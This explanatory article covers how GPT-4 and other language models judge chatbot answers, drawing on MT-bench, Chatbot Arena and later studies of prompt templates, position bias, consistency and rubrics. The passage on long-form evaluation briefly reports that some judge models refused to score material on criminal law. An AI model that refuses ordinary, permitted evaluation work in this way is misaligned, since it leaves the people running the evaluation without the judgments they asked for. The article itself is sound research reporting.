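# GPT-4 as a judge of chatbot answers: prompts, position bias, consistency, and disagreement with BLEU and ROUGE

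## Why a language model is asked to judge chatbots

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to assess the answers of other models. A program sends the judge a question, one or more chatbot answers and instructions. The judge returns a score or names a winner, usually with a short explanation. Researchers began using LLM judges in the spring of 2023, mostly OpenAI's GPT-4, because chatbots had started doing things that existing tests could not grade.

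Those tests relied mostly on closed questions. In MMLU, a typical example, the model answers multiple-choice exam questions by picking a letter, and a program checks the letter against a key. Chatbot users make more open-ended requests. For one question in a later test, the model has to write a travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Nobody can write an answer key for the first request in advance, because two good posts might not share a single sentence.

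A model can score well on closed questions and still answer open ones badly. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared LLaMA-13B, a Meta model trained only to continue text, with a smaller LLaMA that they had trained further on about 3,000 chatbot conversations. LLaMA-13B scored higher on the closed questions of MMLU, 47.0 to 37.3, but much lower on open-ended questions, 2.61 to 5.95 out of 10. GPT-4 gave the open-ended scores, so they can't prove that GPT-4 judges well, but the transcripts make the difference plausible. Asked for three examples of how the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life, LLaMA-13B listed "increasing the money supply" three times with small variations. Vicuna-13B, a chatbot built on the same model, wrote about interest rates, inflation and jobs.

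Before 2023, automatic grading of free text usually relied on overlap metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE. These count the word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer that people have already accepted as good, so a good answer in different words scores low.

The remaining option was to ask people. Their preference is the obvious standard for a product they talk to, and Zheng and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard. To get about 3,000 votes on six chatbots, they recruited 58 raters, mostly graduate students, and paid them $20 for every 20 questions, or around $35 an hour. That is a dollar a question, and it gives a rater less than two minutes to read two conversations and choose between them. Each question is cheap, but six chatbots make 15 pairs and twenty make 190, and a team that changes its model every week can't recruit 58 raters each time.

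GPT-4 looked like a plausible stand-in for human judges because of how companies train such models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Zheng and colleagues reasoned that a model trained this way already reflects a good deal of human taste. GPT-4 also costs little to run again and gives reasons for its verdicts, though the reasons can be fluent even when the verdict is wrong.

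### Three ways to put the question

Suppose a user asks how to keep fresh basil for a week, and three chatbots reply. Chatbot A recommends standing the stems in a glass of water on the counter. Chatbot B gives the same advice, with a reminder to change the water and a warning that the fridge blackens the leaves. Chatbot C recommends the fridge.

In single-answer scoring, the judge receives one answer per prompt and scores it, often from 1 to 10. It might give answer A a 7, B a 9 and C a 3 without comparing them directly.

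In pairwise comparison, the judge compares two answers to the same question and either picks the better one or declares a tie. Three answers make three pairs, and here B would presumably beat both A and C, and A would beat C.

In list ranking, the judge sees three or more answers at once and puts them in order: B, A, C.

| Format | The judge sees | The judge returns | Prompts for 3 answers | Prompts for 20 answers |
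|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer scoring | one answer | a number | 3 | 20 |
| Pairwise comparison | two answers | the better one, or a tie | 3 | 190 |
| List ranking | all the answers | an order | 1 | 1 |

As the last column shows, the main practical problem with comparing every pair is that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers. Single-answer scoring needs only one judgment per answer, but Zheng and colleagues expected it to miss small differences between two good answers and its scores to change more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

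Real set-ups often mix the formats, so the survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) classifies the input (one answer, two, or a list) separately from the output (scores, a ranking, or a selection of the best). The evaluation that made GPT-4 famous as a chatbot judge mixed formats by putting two answers in one prompt and asking for a score for each.

### The Vicuna benchmark

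Kocmi and Federmann had already prompted ChatGPT to rate translations, and in March 2023 *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023) extended this approach to machine-written text in general. At the end of that month, LMSYS's blog post *Vicuna* (2023) applied it to chatbots. The group, made up of students and academics from UC Berkeley and several other universities, had trained LLaMA on some 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, and needed to show that the resulting chatbot, Vicuna-13B, performed well.

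The Vicuna team used GPT-4 both to write test questions and to grade chatbots' answers. The questions covered eight categories, including roleplay, coding and maths, and Fermi problems (rough estimates of quantities that nobody can look up). The team kept ten questions per category, making up the 80-question Vicuna benchmark. They collected answers from five chatbots, paired Vicuna's answers with each rival's, and asked GPT-4 to rate both out of 10 on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail.

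GPT-4 preferred Vicuna to LLaMA and to Alpaca, Stanford's LLaMA-based chatbot, on more than 90% of the questions. It rated Vicuna at least as good as ChatGPT on 45%. Vicuna's scores totalled 638 points, 92% of ChatGPT's 693, which was the basis for the claim in the post's title that Vicuna had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. The claim had an asterisk linking it to a footnote describing the evaluation as "fun and non-scientific". The team had already noticed that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code and maths.

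The asterisk was deserved, because GPT-4 rarely gave a score close to zero, and so a ratio of such totals means very little. By the same arithmetic, LLaMA-13B, with 513 points to Vicuna's 694, would have 74% of Vicuna's quality, although GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer nearly every time. Vicuna's total also changed with its opponent. On the same 80 questions, it got 704 points beside Alpaca and 638 beside ChatGPT. When GPT-4 scores two answers together, each score is partly a comparison.

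LMSYS defended the method in a post, arguing that GPT-4's rankings were highly consistent and its explanations detailed. The post included no human ratings for comparison.

### Chatbot Arena and MT-bench

About a month later, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) began collecting human votes through *Chatbot Arena*, a free website where anyone could type a question and get answers from two anonymous models side by side. Users can continue the conversation or vote for the better model, and the site reveals the names only after the vote. Votes cast with the names showing don't count. The test covers whatever visitors ask, rather than a fixed list of questions.

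The first week brought 4,700 valid votes on nine open models. Voting blind, people ranked Vicuna-13B first, Alpaca-13B fourth and LLaMA-13B eighth, the same order GPT-4 had given the three. This was an easy test because the three models differ a lot. ChatGPT was not yet included, so the votes could not check the 90% claim.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues introduced MT-bench in their June 2023 paper. It is easy to confuse with the Vicuna benchmark, which also has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories. But people wrote the MT-bench questions, and each has a second turn that builds on the first, as with the Hawaii post. In one maths question, the chatbot has to find the value of a cubic function at 2 and then the points where the function equals zero. The categories are writing, roleplay, extraction (pulling facts out of a text), reasoning, maths, coding, science and engineering, and the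 humanities and social sciences.

The paper used both test beds to compare GPT-4 with people. MT-bench was the controlled test, in which the 58 paid raters judged answers to known questions. Chatbot Arena had by then collected about 30,000 votes from unpaid visitors, on questions of every kind and without such controls. MT-bench has only 80 questions, and after three years any model may have been trained on them. Arena's questions are always new, but nobody checks whether voters know the right answers. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), written by the site's own developers, mentions the "noisy nature of human preferences".

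LLM judges have not replaced human votes. The voting site, which shortened its name to Arena in January 2026, has become a company. Its June 2026 post, *$100M in eight months*, puts the total at more than 82 million votes. Constantin (2026) reported the same month, in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, that AI developers pay for detailed analyses of these votes. It is hard to see why they would if prompting a language model were a perfect substitute for human votes.

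### What the judges do now

Benchmarks are still the most visible use of LLM judges. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, name AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench among the tests that adopted them after MT-bench, and point to hundreds of companies' systems in which a judge checks another model's output.

A newer use of LLM judges is to pick the best of many answers a model has written to one question, before the user sees any of them. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) does this with a knockout tournament. In each match, several LLM judges each compare two candidates on a single aspect, and the majority's choice advances. Eight candidates require seven matches, while comparing every pair would take 28. Across five subject areas and three answer-writing models, the tournament picked better answers than the alternatives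 tested, including a set of judges that approved or rejected each candidate on its own. The gains were largest on open-ended tasks. A single general-purpose pairwise judge with the same computing budget also did worse, so both comparing candidates and judging aspects separately seem to matter.

Developers also use LLM judges in training, to label or filter the examples from which a new model learns. In reinforcement learning, the verdict can itself be the reward. In one scheme from *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), a paper on long research-style answers, a judge compares every pair of answers the model wrote to the same query, and each answer's reward depends on the share of its comparisons that it won. A judge's biases matter more in training than on a leaderboard, because the model learns to write the kind of answer that wins.

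### Agreeing with itself and agreeing with people

All these uses depend on the judge being reliable, which means both consistent and accurate. A consistent judge gives the same verdict when someone repeats the question or swaps the order of the two answers. Accuracy means matching the right answer on tasks that have one, such as maths problems. For tasks without one, such as writing a travel post, accuracy in practice means agreement with people, measured as the share of questions on which the judge and a human give the same verdict.

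A judge can be consistent without being accurate. One that always picked the first answer, for example, would be perfectly consistent but useless. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people and two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 answers from 0 to 100. Each model scored every answer three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%. But their scores correlated only weakly with the human average, at 0.275 and 0.340 (1 would be a perfect match), and LLaMA-3-8B scored answers 23 points too high on average. The people's scores correlated with one another at 0.967, so disagreement among them doesn't explain the weak correlations. Both models are weak judges by 2026 standards, and the answers came from a tiny, outdated model, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of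 how a GPT-4-class judge would perform.

Norman and colleagues found something similar on a larger scale, with 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments. Two of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, scored above 0.95 for repeatability but still had a strong position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Repeating the same prompt can't reveal this bias because the answers stay in the same order, so testing for it requires swapping them.

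Judges also disagree with one another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges matched their own earlier verdicts 86% of the time, at a setting that makes their output fairly random, but matched other judges only 76% of the time. When two judges give different verdicts on the same pair, at least one must disagree with any given person's verdict.

Consistency matters because it limits how accurate a judge can be. If a judge changes its verdict on 20% of pairs when the two answers are swapped, at most one of its two verdicts on each of those pairs can match a given person's. Over both orders, it can therefore agree with that person at most 90% of the time. A judge that never changes its verdict can agree with the person anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time.

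## How the judge is prompted

The prompt for an LLM judge is a template, a fixed text into which a program inserts the question and the answers. Two templates from 2023, one from the Vicuna benchmark and one from MT-bench, show the main design choices, and researchers still borrow from both.

### The parts of the prompt

The MT-bench template for pairwise comparison starts by giving the model the role of an impartial judge of two AI assistants. The judge should choose the assistant that follows the user's instructions and answers the question better, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It should compare the answers in a short explanation, without letting their order, their length or the assistants' names influence the verdict. A model can still ignore these warnings, and changes in wording alter how strongly the order affects the verdict. The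 last instruction is to end with a letter in double square brackets, A or B for the winner and C for a tie.

The user's question and the two answers follow the instructions. Lines marking the start and end of each answer help the judge tell them apart, especially when the answers contain their own headings and lists. The labels "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" hide which model wrote each answer.

The human raters in the same study read almost the same instructions as GPT-4, but they clicked a button to give their verdict, while GPT-4 wrote its verdict in brackets. Zheng and colleagues also asked the raters to use the tie button sparingly, an instruction missing from GPT-4's template. Any comparison of how often people and GPT-4 declared ties should account for this difference.

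A program searches the judge's reply for the letter in double brackets, which distinguish the verdict from any other "A" in the explanation. Weak judges often leave out the bracketed letter. When Zheng and colleagues tried Vicuna-13B as a judge, between 22.5% and 78.8% of its replies had no readable verdict, depending on the template, while GPT-4 always gave one. Vicuna-13B would write that answer A was better than answer B but omit the brackets.

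With current models, the format of the verdict is rarely a problem. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, sent 17,000 judge prompts to GPT-4.1 and could read the verdict in all but four of the replies. Long documents cause different failures. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested judges on texts averaging more than 9,000 tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and writes). Some prompts were too long for the model, and some judges refused to score material on criminal law. Chen and colleagues counted these cases as wrong verdicts, so the judges scored lower than they would have if the cases had been dropped.

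### Scores first or explanation first

The older Vicuna template has the same ingredients in a different order.

| | Vicuna template | MT-bench pairwise template |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the instructions | after the answers | before the answers |
| Criteria | helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of detail | those four (nearly word for word), plus depth and creativity |
| What the judge writes first | two scores from 1 to 10 on one line | a short comparison |
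| What the judge writes last | an explanation | A, B or C |
| How it declares a tie | equal scores | the letter C |

The timing of the judge's explanation matters most here. A language model writes one token at a time and computes each token from the prompt and whatever it has written so far. In the Vicuna layout the two scores come first, so the explanation can't have informed them. Instead, the scores influence the explanation. After writing a 7 and an 8, for example, the model writes an explanation that fits those scores.

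Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) pointed this out in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* and rewrote the template. They kept the four criteria and the two scores but moved the explanation before the scores, which brought GPT-4's verdicts slightly closer to people's.

Asking for the explanation first lets the reasons affect the verdict but doesn't ensure that they do. In one MT-bench case, the user wanted the total price of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which is $280. One assistant answered $115 and the other $295. The template asked for the explanation before the verdict, but GPT-4 began its explanation by declaring the $295 answer correct. It then worked out the three subtotals correctly, as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295. When GPT-4 was given only the question, it answered $280.

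Developers can also drop the explanation, which saves money because the judge writes one label instead of several paragraphs. According to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), most judges do worse without an explanation, though a few of the strongest do about as well without it on difficult pairs. In Yorke's experiment, GPT-4.1 compared the same two models' answers to 500 questions, sometimes reasoning first and sometimes returning only a label. Without the reasoning, ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of the questions. When Yorke reran the comparisons, the label-only judge changed its outcome on 5.6% of questions, against 21.2% for the judge that reasoned, but this consistency doesn't show that its verdicts were better. The label-only prompt also lacked the usual instructions to write a reference answer and look for errors, so the missing reasoning may not explain the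 whole difference.

The Vicuna layout is still in use. The prompt for GPT-4o in *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (2026) puts the two scores on the first line and a short explanation underneath. It allows scores in quarter-point steps and forbids equal scores, so the judge has to pick a winner even between two answers of the same quality.

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before the visible reply, so they can think before scoring even when the template puts the scores first. The extra thinking doesn't reliably help. When Chen and colleagues switched on the thinking mode of Qwen3-32B, an open model, it judged some kinds of text better, but its average accuracy fell from 57.6% to 52.5%.

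### Five answers in one prompt

The pairwise template can be extended to more than two answers. In *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to rank five versions of one model that they had trained by different methods. Their prompt contains one question and all five answers. GPT-4 has to compare the answers, explain briefly, and then write each assistant's name with a score from 1 to 10. It may give equal scores but is told to distinguish the answers as much as possible. The researchers then sorted the scores to get the ranking.

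One question was whether job creation or technological progress matters more as automation spreads. GPT-4 gave 8.5 to a paragraph that weighed both, 8 to a longer answer with numbered points, 6 and 5.5 to two short answers in favour of progress, and 4 to the two-word answer "Technological progress".

Turning scores into ranks discards the distances between them, so a lead of a tenth of a point counts as one place, the same as a lead of three points. The version called SFT had a higher average score over all the questions than the one called FA, 6.45 to 6.05. But when Hu and colleagues ranked the five answers to each question and averaged the ranks, FA had the better average rank.

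The template also shows GPT-4 the real names of the training methods, including PPO, a well-known reinforcement learning algorithm, and then warns it not to favour certain names. This flaw was avoidable, since labelling the methods with neutral letters would have made the warning unnecessary.

### Conversations with two turns

Each MT-bench question has a follow-up, so a judge comparing two chatbots must read two questions and four replies. Zheng and colleagues first split the turns into two prompts, but GPT-4 had trouble finding the earlier reply that a follow-up referred to.

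In one example, a user asks for five artworks that could become interactive experiences for children, then for a concrete plan, with a budget, for "your second example". Assistant A's second example was Dalí's *The Persistence of Memory* and Assistant B's was the *Mona Lisa*. Each planned an experience around its own choice, so both had apparently done as the user asked. GPT-4 used only B's list to identify the second example, so it treated the *Mona Lisa* as the correct painting and marked A down for using a different one.

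The solution was a revised template that shows each conversation whole. It prints everything the user and Assistant A wrote, in order, between two markers, and then the whole conversation with Assistant B. The judge still concentrates on the second question, but "your second example" now follows only one list in each block. Zheng and colleagues write that this greatly reduced the mix-ups, though they give no count. The revised prompt is longer, and it includes both first-turn replies even when the follow-up doesn't depend on them.

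### What a single verdict hides

The MT-bench template lists six criteria but requires a single letter as the verdict. It leaves the model to weigh the criteria, including how much creativity makes up for a factual mistake. Zheng and colleagues list this merging of criteria among their study's limitations.

Suppose a parent asks for a bedtime story that explains why the moon changes shape. Answer A gets the astronomy right but reads like a textbook. Answer B is charming, but in its story the Earth's shadow causes the phases, which is wrong. A judge scores both on three criteria, and a program combines the scores in two ways:

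| | Accuracy | Creativity | Detail | All criteria count equally | Accuracy counts half, the others a quarter each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 9 | 4 | 6 | 6.33 | **7.00** |
| Answer B | 4 | 9 | 7 | **6.67** | 6.00 |

The scores are the same in both cases, but the winner changes. If accuracy has weight *w* and the other two criteria share the rest equally, A's total is 5 + 4*w* and B's is 8 − 4*w*. The totals are equal at *w* = 0.375, and A wins when *w* is higher. If the judge returns only a letter, a reader can't tell how close its weighting was to that threshold.

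Leaving a criterion out of the prompt is even riskier. Hu and colleagues' list prompt includes helpfulness, relevance and level of detail, but not accuracy. One of their questions was how many text messages people send worldwide in a minute, and it required step-by-step reasoning. One answer put the number at 200 million and cited a report. Another cited 70 billion messages a day, which is less than 50 million a minute. At least one must be badly wrong. GPT-4 gave the first answer a 9, praising its detail and use of the report, and gave the second a 7.

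A prompt can also rank the criteria instead of weighting and summing them. Yorke compared the usual criteria of Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions, with a version that put factual and technical accuracy first, even when the other answer was more helpful. Under a rule like that, the moon story with the wrong astronomy would lose to an accurate one, however charming it was. The new criteria changed the outcome (win, tie or loss) on 26.9% of the questions, but most of that was noise, because rerunning the original prompt changed 21.2%. After allowing for the reruns of both prompts, Yorke attributes 6.7 percentage points to the new instructions. The overall score moved by only half a point out of 100, because the changes in the two directions nearly cancelled. All 500 questions were about coding or maths, where the accurate answer is usually also the helpful one, so the choice of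 criteria may well matter more for writing tasks.

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to check how far a judge's overall verdict follows from the criteria, when the judge gives both a score per criterion and an overall verdict. One regression finds the weights that best reproduce the verdict from the scores, and a second also allows for curved effects and interactions between criteria. The better fit of the two shows how much of the variation in the verdicts these regressions can explain from the criterion scores. The result ranged from 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 74% for GPT-4o-mini. The unexplained variation could be due to bias, random noise or a sensible consideration missing from the criteria.

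Models probably also differ in the hidden weight they give each attribute of an answer, such as directness or humour. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of 87 such attributes, found that judges can agree on the attributes of two answers and still disagree about which answer is better overall.

### One criterion at a time

The alternative is to ask about each criterion separately. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization*, tried this on summaries of 100 news articles by 12 systems. Three experts had already scored all 1,200 summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

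- coherence: how well the sentences work together
- consistency: whether the facts match the article
- fluency: the quality of the individual sentences
- relevance: whether the summary picks out the important content

Each prompt named one criterion and defined it, then asked the judge for a one-sentence reason followed by a score.

GPT-4 didn't always stick to the criterion it was asked to score. It described one summary as coherent and grammatically correct but gave it 3 out of 5 for fluency because it contained too little information about the incident. It gave another summary 1 for fluency because it was a single sentence with too little detail. Missing information should count against relevance instead. GPT-4 also lowered consistency scores when summaries left out details, although an omission doesn't contradict the article. Shen and colleagues didn't count how often GPT-4 did this,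 but they found that ChatGPT gave reasons unrelated to consistency in 42% of its consistency judgments on the weakest system and in 10% on one of the best.

GPT-4's average scores were about a point higher than the experts' for coherence and relevance, and slightly higher for consistency. Its average was lower only for fluency, at 4.29 compared with the experts' 4.61.

GPT-4's generous scoring also hid differences between summaries. It gave one system 5 out of 5 for consistency on all 100 summaries. The experts' average for that system was 4.96, so GPT-4's scores were almost exactly right for the system as a whole. But the experts must have given some of the summaries less than 5, and GPT-4's scores couldn't show which.

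Shen and colleagues also tried a multiple-choice prompt, in which ChatGPT picked one of five ready-made descriptions instead of writing its own reason. This left no room for irrelevant reasons, and the average fluency score ChatGPT gave rose from 2.59 to 3.66, closer to the experts' 4.61. But its agreement with the experts on individual summaries improved only for coherence and fluency, and got worse for consistency and relevance.

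People, too, let one quality influence their rating of another, which psychologists call the halo effect. It is hard to measure because good answers are often good in several ways at once. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), GPT-4o's scores for correctness, completeness and style were so closely correlated that one underlying factor largely accounted for all three in a statistical analysis. That could be the halo effect, or better chatbots may simply write answers that are more correct, more complete and better styled.

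*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares halo in LLM judges and human raters on two sets of school essays that people had scored trait by trait. It measures halo as the correlation left between the traits after a statistical adjustment. On one set, the median judge had a correlation of 0.19, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the other, it was 0.37, against 0.53 and 0.59. No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set. Halo is therefore a poor reason to prefer human raters, at least for essays.

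Developers can reduce the risk by giving each criterion its own prompt, so that no prompt includes the judge's other scores. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate prompts as its main procedure for this reason. Scoring ten criteria then takes ten prompts per answer instead of one. Even when a prompt names only one criterion, another can still affect the score, as happened with GPT-4's fluency scores.

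### G-Eval: steps, a form and a weighted score

G-Eval, a method from 2023, also scores one criterion at a time, but it first has the model write the evaluation steps. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the developer asks the model to list the steps it would take to evaluate, for example, the coherence of a summary, and adds them to the judge prompt. The model then fills in a form.

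*Open-Domain Text Evaluation via Contrastive Distribution Methods* (2023) contains an example of such a form, adapted from the original to rate a dialogue. It gives the task, the criterion (overall quality, from 1 to 10), two steps (read the dialogue carefully, then assign a score) and the dialogue. It ends with a blank headed "Evaluation Form (scores ONLY)", where the judge enters a score without an explanation. The only reasoning before the score is a general procedure for the task, which doesn't address the particular text being judged.

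The last part of the method is a calculation. Before a model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token it could write. G-Eval reads off the probabilities of the possible scores, rescales them so that they add up to 1, and takes the weighted average. On a scale from 1 to 5:

score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

Two summaries might each have 4 as the most likely score, with a probability of 0.6. If the first also has a probability of 0.1 for a 3 and 0.3 for a 5, its probability-weighted average is 4.2. If the second has 0.3 for a 3 and 0.1 for a 5, its average is 3.8. Without weighting, the judge would most likely give both a 4. The weighted score separates them, though it can't correct a judge that puts most of the probability on a wrong score. It might have distinguished some of the 100 summaries that all got full marks from GPT-4.

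Some companies don't show customers these probabilities, but a developer can estimate them by running the same prompt many times with random variation switched on and counting how often each score appears. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) runs G-Eval 20 times for this purpose. The estimate is rough, since 20 runs can only give probabilities in steps of 0.05, and it costs 20 times as much as a single score.

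### Rubrics

Recent work often splits the criteria much more finely. A rubric in this sense is a list of yes-or-no checks written for one particular question. For the moon story, the checks might include whether it attributes the phases to the changing view of the moon's sunlit half, and whether a five-year-old could follow it. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) gives the usual formula. The judge returns a 1 for each check that the answer passes and a 0 for each that it fails, and the total is

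score = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*v*ₖ

where the *v*s are the verdicts on the *k* checks and the *w*s are weights that add up to 1. Most rubric judges set every weight to 1/*k*. Equal weights look neutral, but they let the length of the list decide what matters. If six of eight checks concern formatting and two concern accuracy, accuracy counts for a quarter of the score, whether or not anyone intended that.

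Weighting the verdicts equally also ignores how reliable each one is. A judge can be almost certain whether an answer keeps to a word limit, but much less certain whether its tone is right. Giving less weight to uncertain verdicts would reduce noise, but it would also push the score towards whatever is easy to check, and many users care more about tone than word count.

Some rubrics explicitly weight their checks by importance. *Autorubric* (2026) had two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, apply 931 of these yes-or-no checks to the output of three research systems. The judges disagreed in 600 of 2,793 cases, or about one in five, and in three-quarters of those Gemini passed the answer and Claude failed it. So yes-or-no questions don't remove differences in strictness. Agreement was lowest on the highest-ranked system, where a reliable judge would be most useful.

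Whether a rubric makes the judge more accurate depends on the task. Chen and colleagues tested seven models, one of them both with and without its thinking mode, and measured how often each judge put two texts in the same order as human experts. On one set of Chinese research reports, a rubric helped all eight judges and raised their average accuracy from 55% to 71%. Their scores ranged from 38% to 64% without the rubric and from 69% to 72% with it, so every judge with the rubric beat the best judge without it. When the judges compared the content of scientific surveys, a rubric made all eight worse, and their average fell from 58% to 49%. When they compared the insight of medical reviews, the average fell from 52% to 48%, slightly below what random guessing would achieve if there were no ties.

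## How the order of answers changes the verdict

Any pairwise prompt has to put one of the two answers first, and that alone can decide the winner. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which a user asks about business etiquette in Japan, and GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B each reply with a list of tips. When GPT-3.5's answer came first, GPT-4 preferred it as more detailed because it covered dress code and language, which Vicuna's didn't. When Vicuna's answer came first, GPT-4 preferred that one as more detailed because it covered forms of address and eye contact. Both observations are correct, since each answer has tips that the other lacks, but GPT-4 mentioned the ones that favoured whichever answer came first, and either explanation would seem sound to someone who hadn't read the other.

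### Measuring the effect

To measure position bias, researchers run every comparison twice, the second time with the answers swapped. Wang and colleagues define the conflict rate over *N* pairs as

conflict rate = (1/*N*) × (number of pairs on which the two verdicts differ)

Swap consistency is the share of pairs on which the verdict stays the same, so if every reply is readable,

swap consistency = 1 − conflict rate

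The verdict here is the answer that wins, whether it is labeled A or B. A judge that replies "A" both before and after the answers are swapped has picked two different answers, which is a conflict. A change from a win to a tie is also a conflict.

A judge that tossed a coin would produce plenty of conflicts without favouring either position, so a third number is needed for the direction. If *F* is the number of pairs on which the conflict favoured the first answer, and *S* the number on which it favoured the second,

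direction = (*S* − *F*) / *N*

Direction runs from −1, when the first answer always wins, to +1, when the second always does. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs and gives the same verdict in both orders on 80 of them. It picks the first answer in both orders on 15 pairs, and the second answer in both orders on the other 5. Its swap consistency is 80%, its conflict rate is 20%, and its direction is (5 − 15)/100 = −0.10.

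### Two experiments from 2023

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 and ChatGPT compare Vicuna-13B's answers to the Vicuna benchmark's 80 questions with those of two opponents, showing each pair of answers in both orders. They used the original Vicuna template, which includes an instruction not to let the order affect the judgment.

| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna's wins when first | Vicuna's wins when second | Conflicts |
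|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 37 of 80 |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 4 of 80 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 66 of 80 |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 42 of 80 |

With GPT-4 as judge, Vicuna beat ChatGPT on just over half the questions when Vicuna's answer came first, and on less than a quarter when it came second. A developer could have chosen the order that gave the more flattering result. Swapping the order changed 37 verdicts but changed Vicuna's number of wins by only 22, because a change between a tie and a loss doesn't affect the number of wins, and some verdicts may have moved in the opposite direction. Against Alpaca, Vicuna won 74 questions in either order, although four verdicts changed.

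The study's most quoted result is that Vicuna could beat ChatGPT on 66 of the 80 questions. The judge was ChatGPT, not GPT-4, and it gave Vicuna those 66 wins when Vicuna's answer came second, but only 2 when it came first.

Zheng and colleagues deliberately made the test harder by having GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn MT-bench question twice, with some random variation, and asking three judges to compare the two answers. Because both answers came from the same model, even people sometimes couldn't tell which was better. With the usual prompt, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of the questions. It favoured the first answer on 30.0% and the second on 5.0%, giving a direction of −0.25. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, favoured the first answer on 75.0% and never favoured the second.

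They also varied the prompt. The table gives each judge's swap consistency.

| Judge | Usual prompt | Two scores instead of a letter | Shortened prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 51.2% | 62.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 55.0% | 38.8% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

The shortened prompt left out the warning about position and the request for an explanation. This lowered GPT-4's consistency by only 2.5 percentage points, or two questions out of 80, so those instructions must have had little effect. Asking for two scores lowered it far more, and the share of questions on which GPT-4 favoured the first answer rose to 46.2%. But the same change made GPT-3.5 more consistent, so the effect of a prompt's wording may depend on the judge.

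### Order matters most when the answers are close

GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the answers in 37 comparisons against ChatGPT and 4 against Alpaca, which suggests that order matters only when the answers are close in quality. For example, if coming first added half a point to an answer's score, the order would change the verdict only when the answers were less than half a point apart. It would decide between answers worth 8.0 and 8.3, but not between answers worth 9 and 6.

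Wang and colleagues grouped the questions by the gap between GPT-4's scores for the two answers. GPT-4's verdicts depended heavily on the order of the answers when the gap was one point or less, and were fairly stable when it was three or more.

Zheng and colleagues varied the opponent instead, with GPT-4 judging GPT-3.5 against three other models:

| GPT-3.5 against | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first | Favoured the second |
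|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 67.5% | 23.8% | 8.8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 73.8% | 23.8% | 2.5% |
| LLaMA-13B | 98.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

The order of the answers changed one verdict in 80 in comparisons with LLaMA-13B, which had no chatbot training. This is better evidence than the score gaps, because it was clear beforehand that LLaMA-13B would write the worst answers.

The type of question matters as well.

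| Category | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first | Favoured the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 86% | 4% | 10% |
| Coding | 86% | 14% | 0% |
| Extraction | 78% | 12% | 10% |
| Reasoning | 76% | 20% | 4% |
| Roleplay | 68% | 30% | 2% |
| Science and engineering | 44% | 54% | 2% |
| Writing | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| Humanities | 36% | 60% | 4% |

In maths one answer is often right and the other wrong, whereas two short essays on economic policy can both be fine. This may be why GPT-4's verdicts on maths and coding are more stable when the order of the answers changes, but Zheng and colleagues warn that these verdicts can often be wrong.

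Answer order can change the verdict even when one answer is objectively correct, if the judge struggles to identify it. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) asks judges which of two formal proofs is correct. Claude Opus 4.5 chose correctly 85.0% of the time when the correct proof came first and 69.7% when it came second. It chose correctly in both orders for 59.8% of the pairs. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a small model specialised in writing such proofs, fell from 94.9% to 9.8%, so it chose the first proof almost regardless of content.

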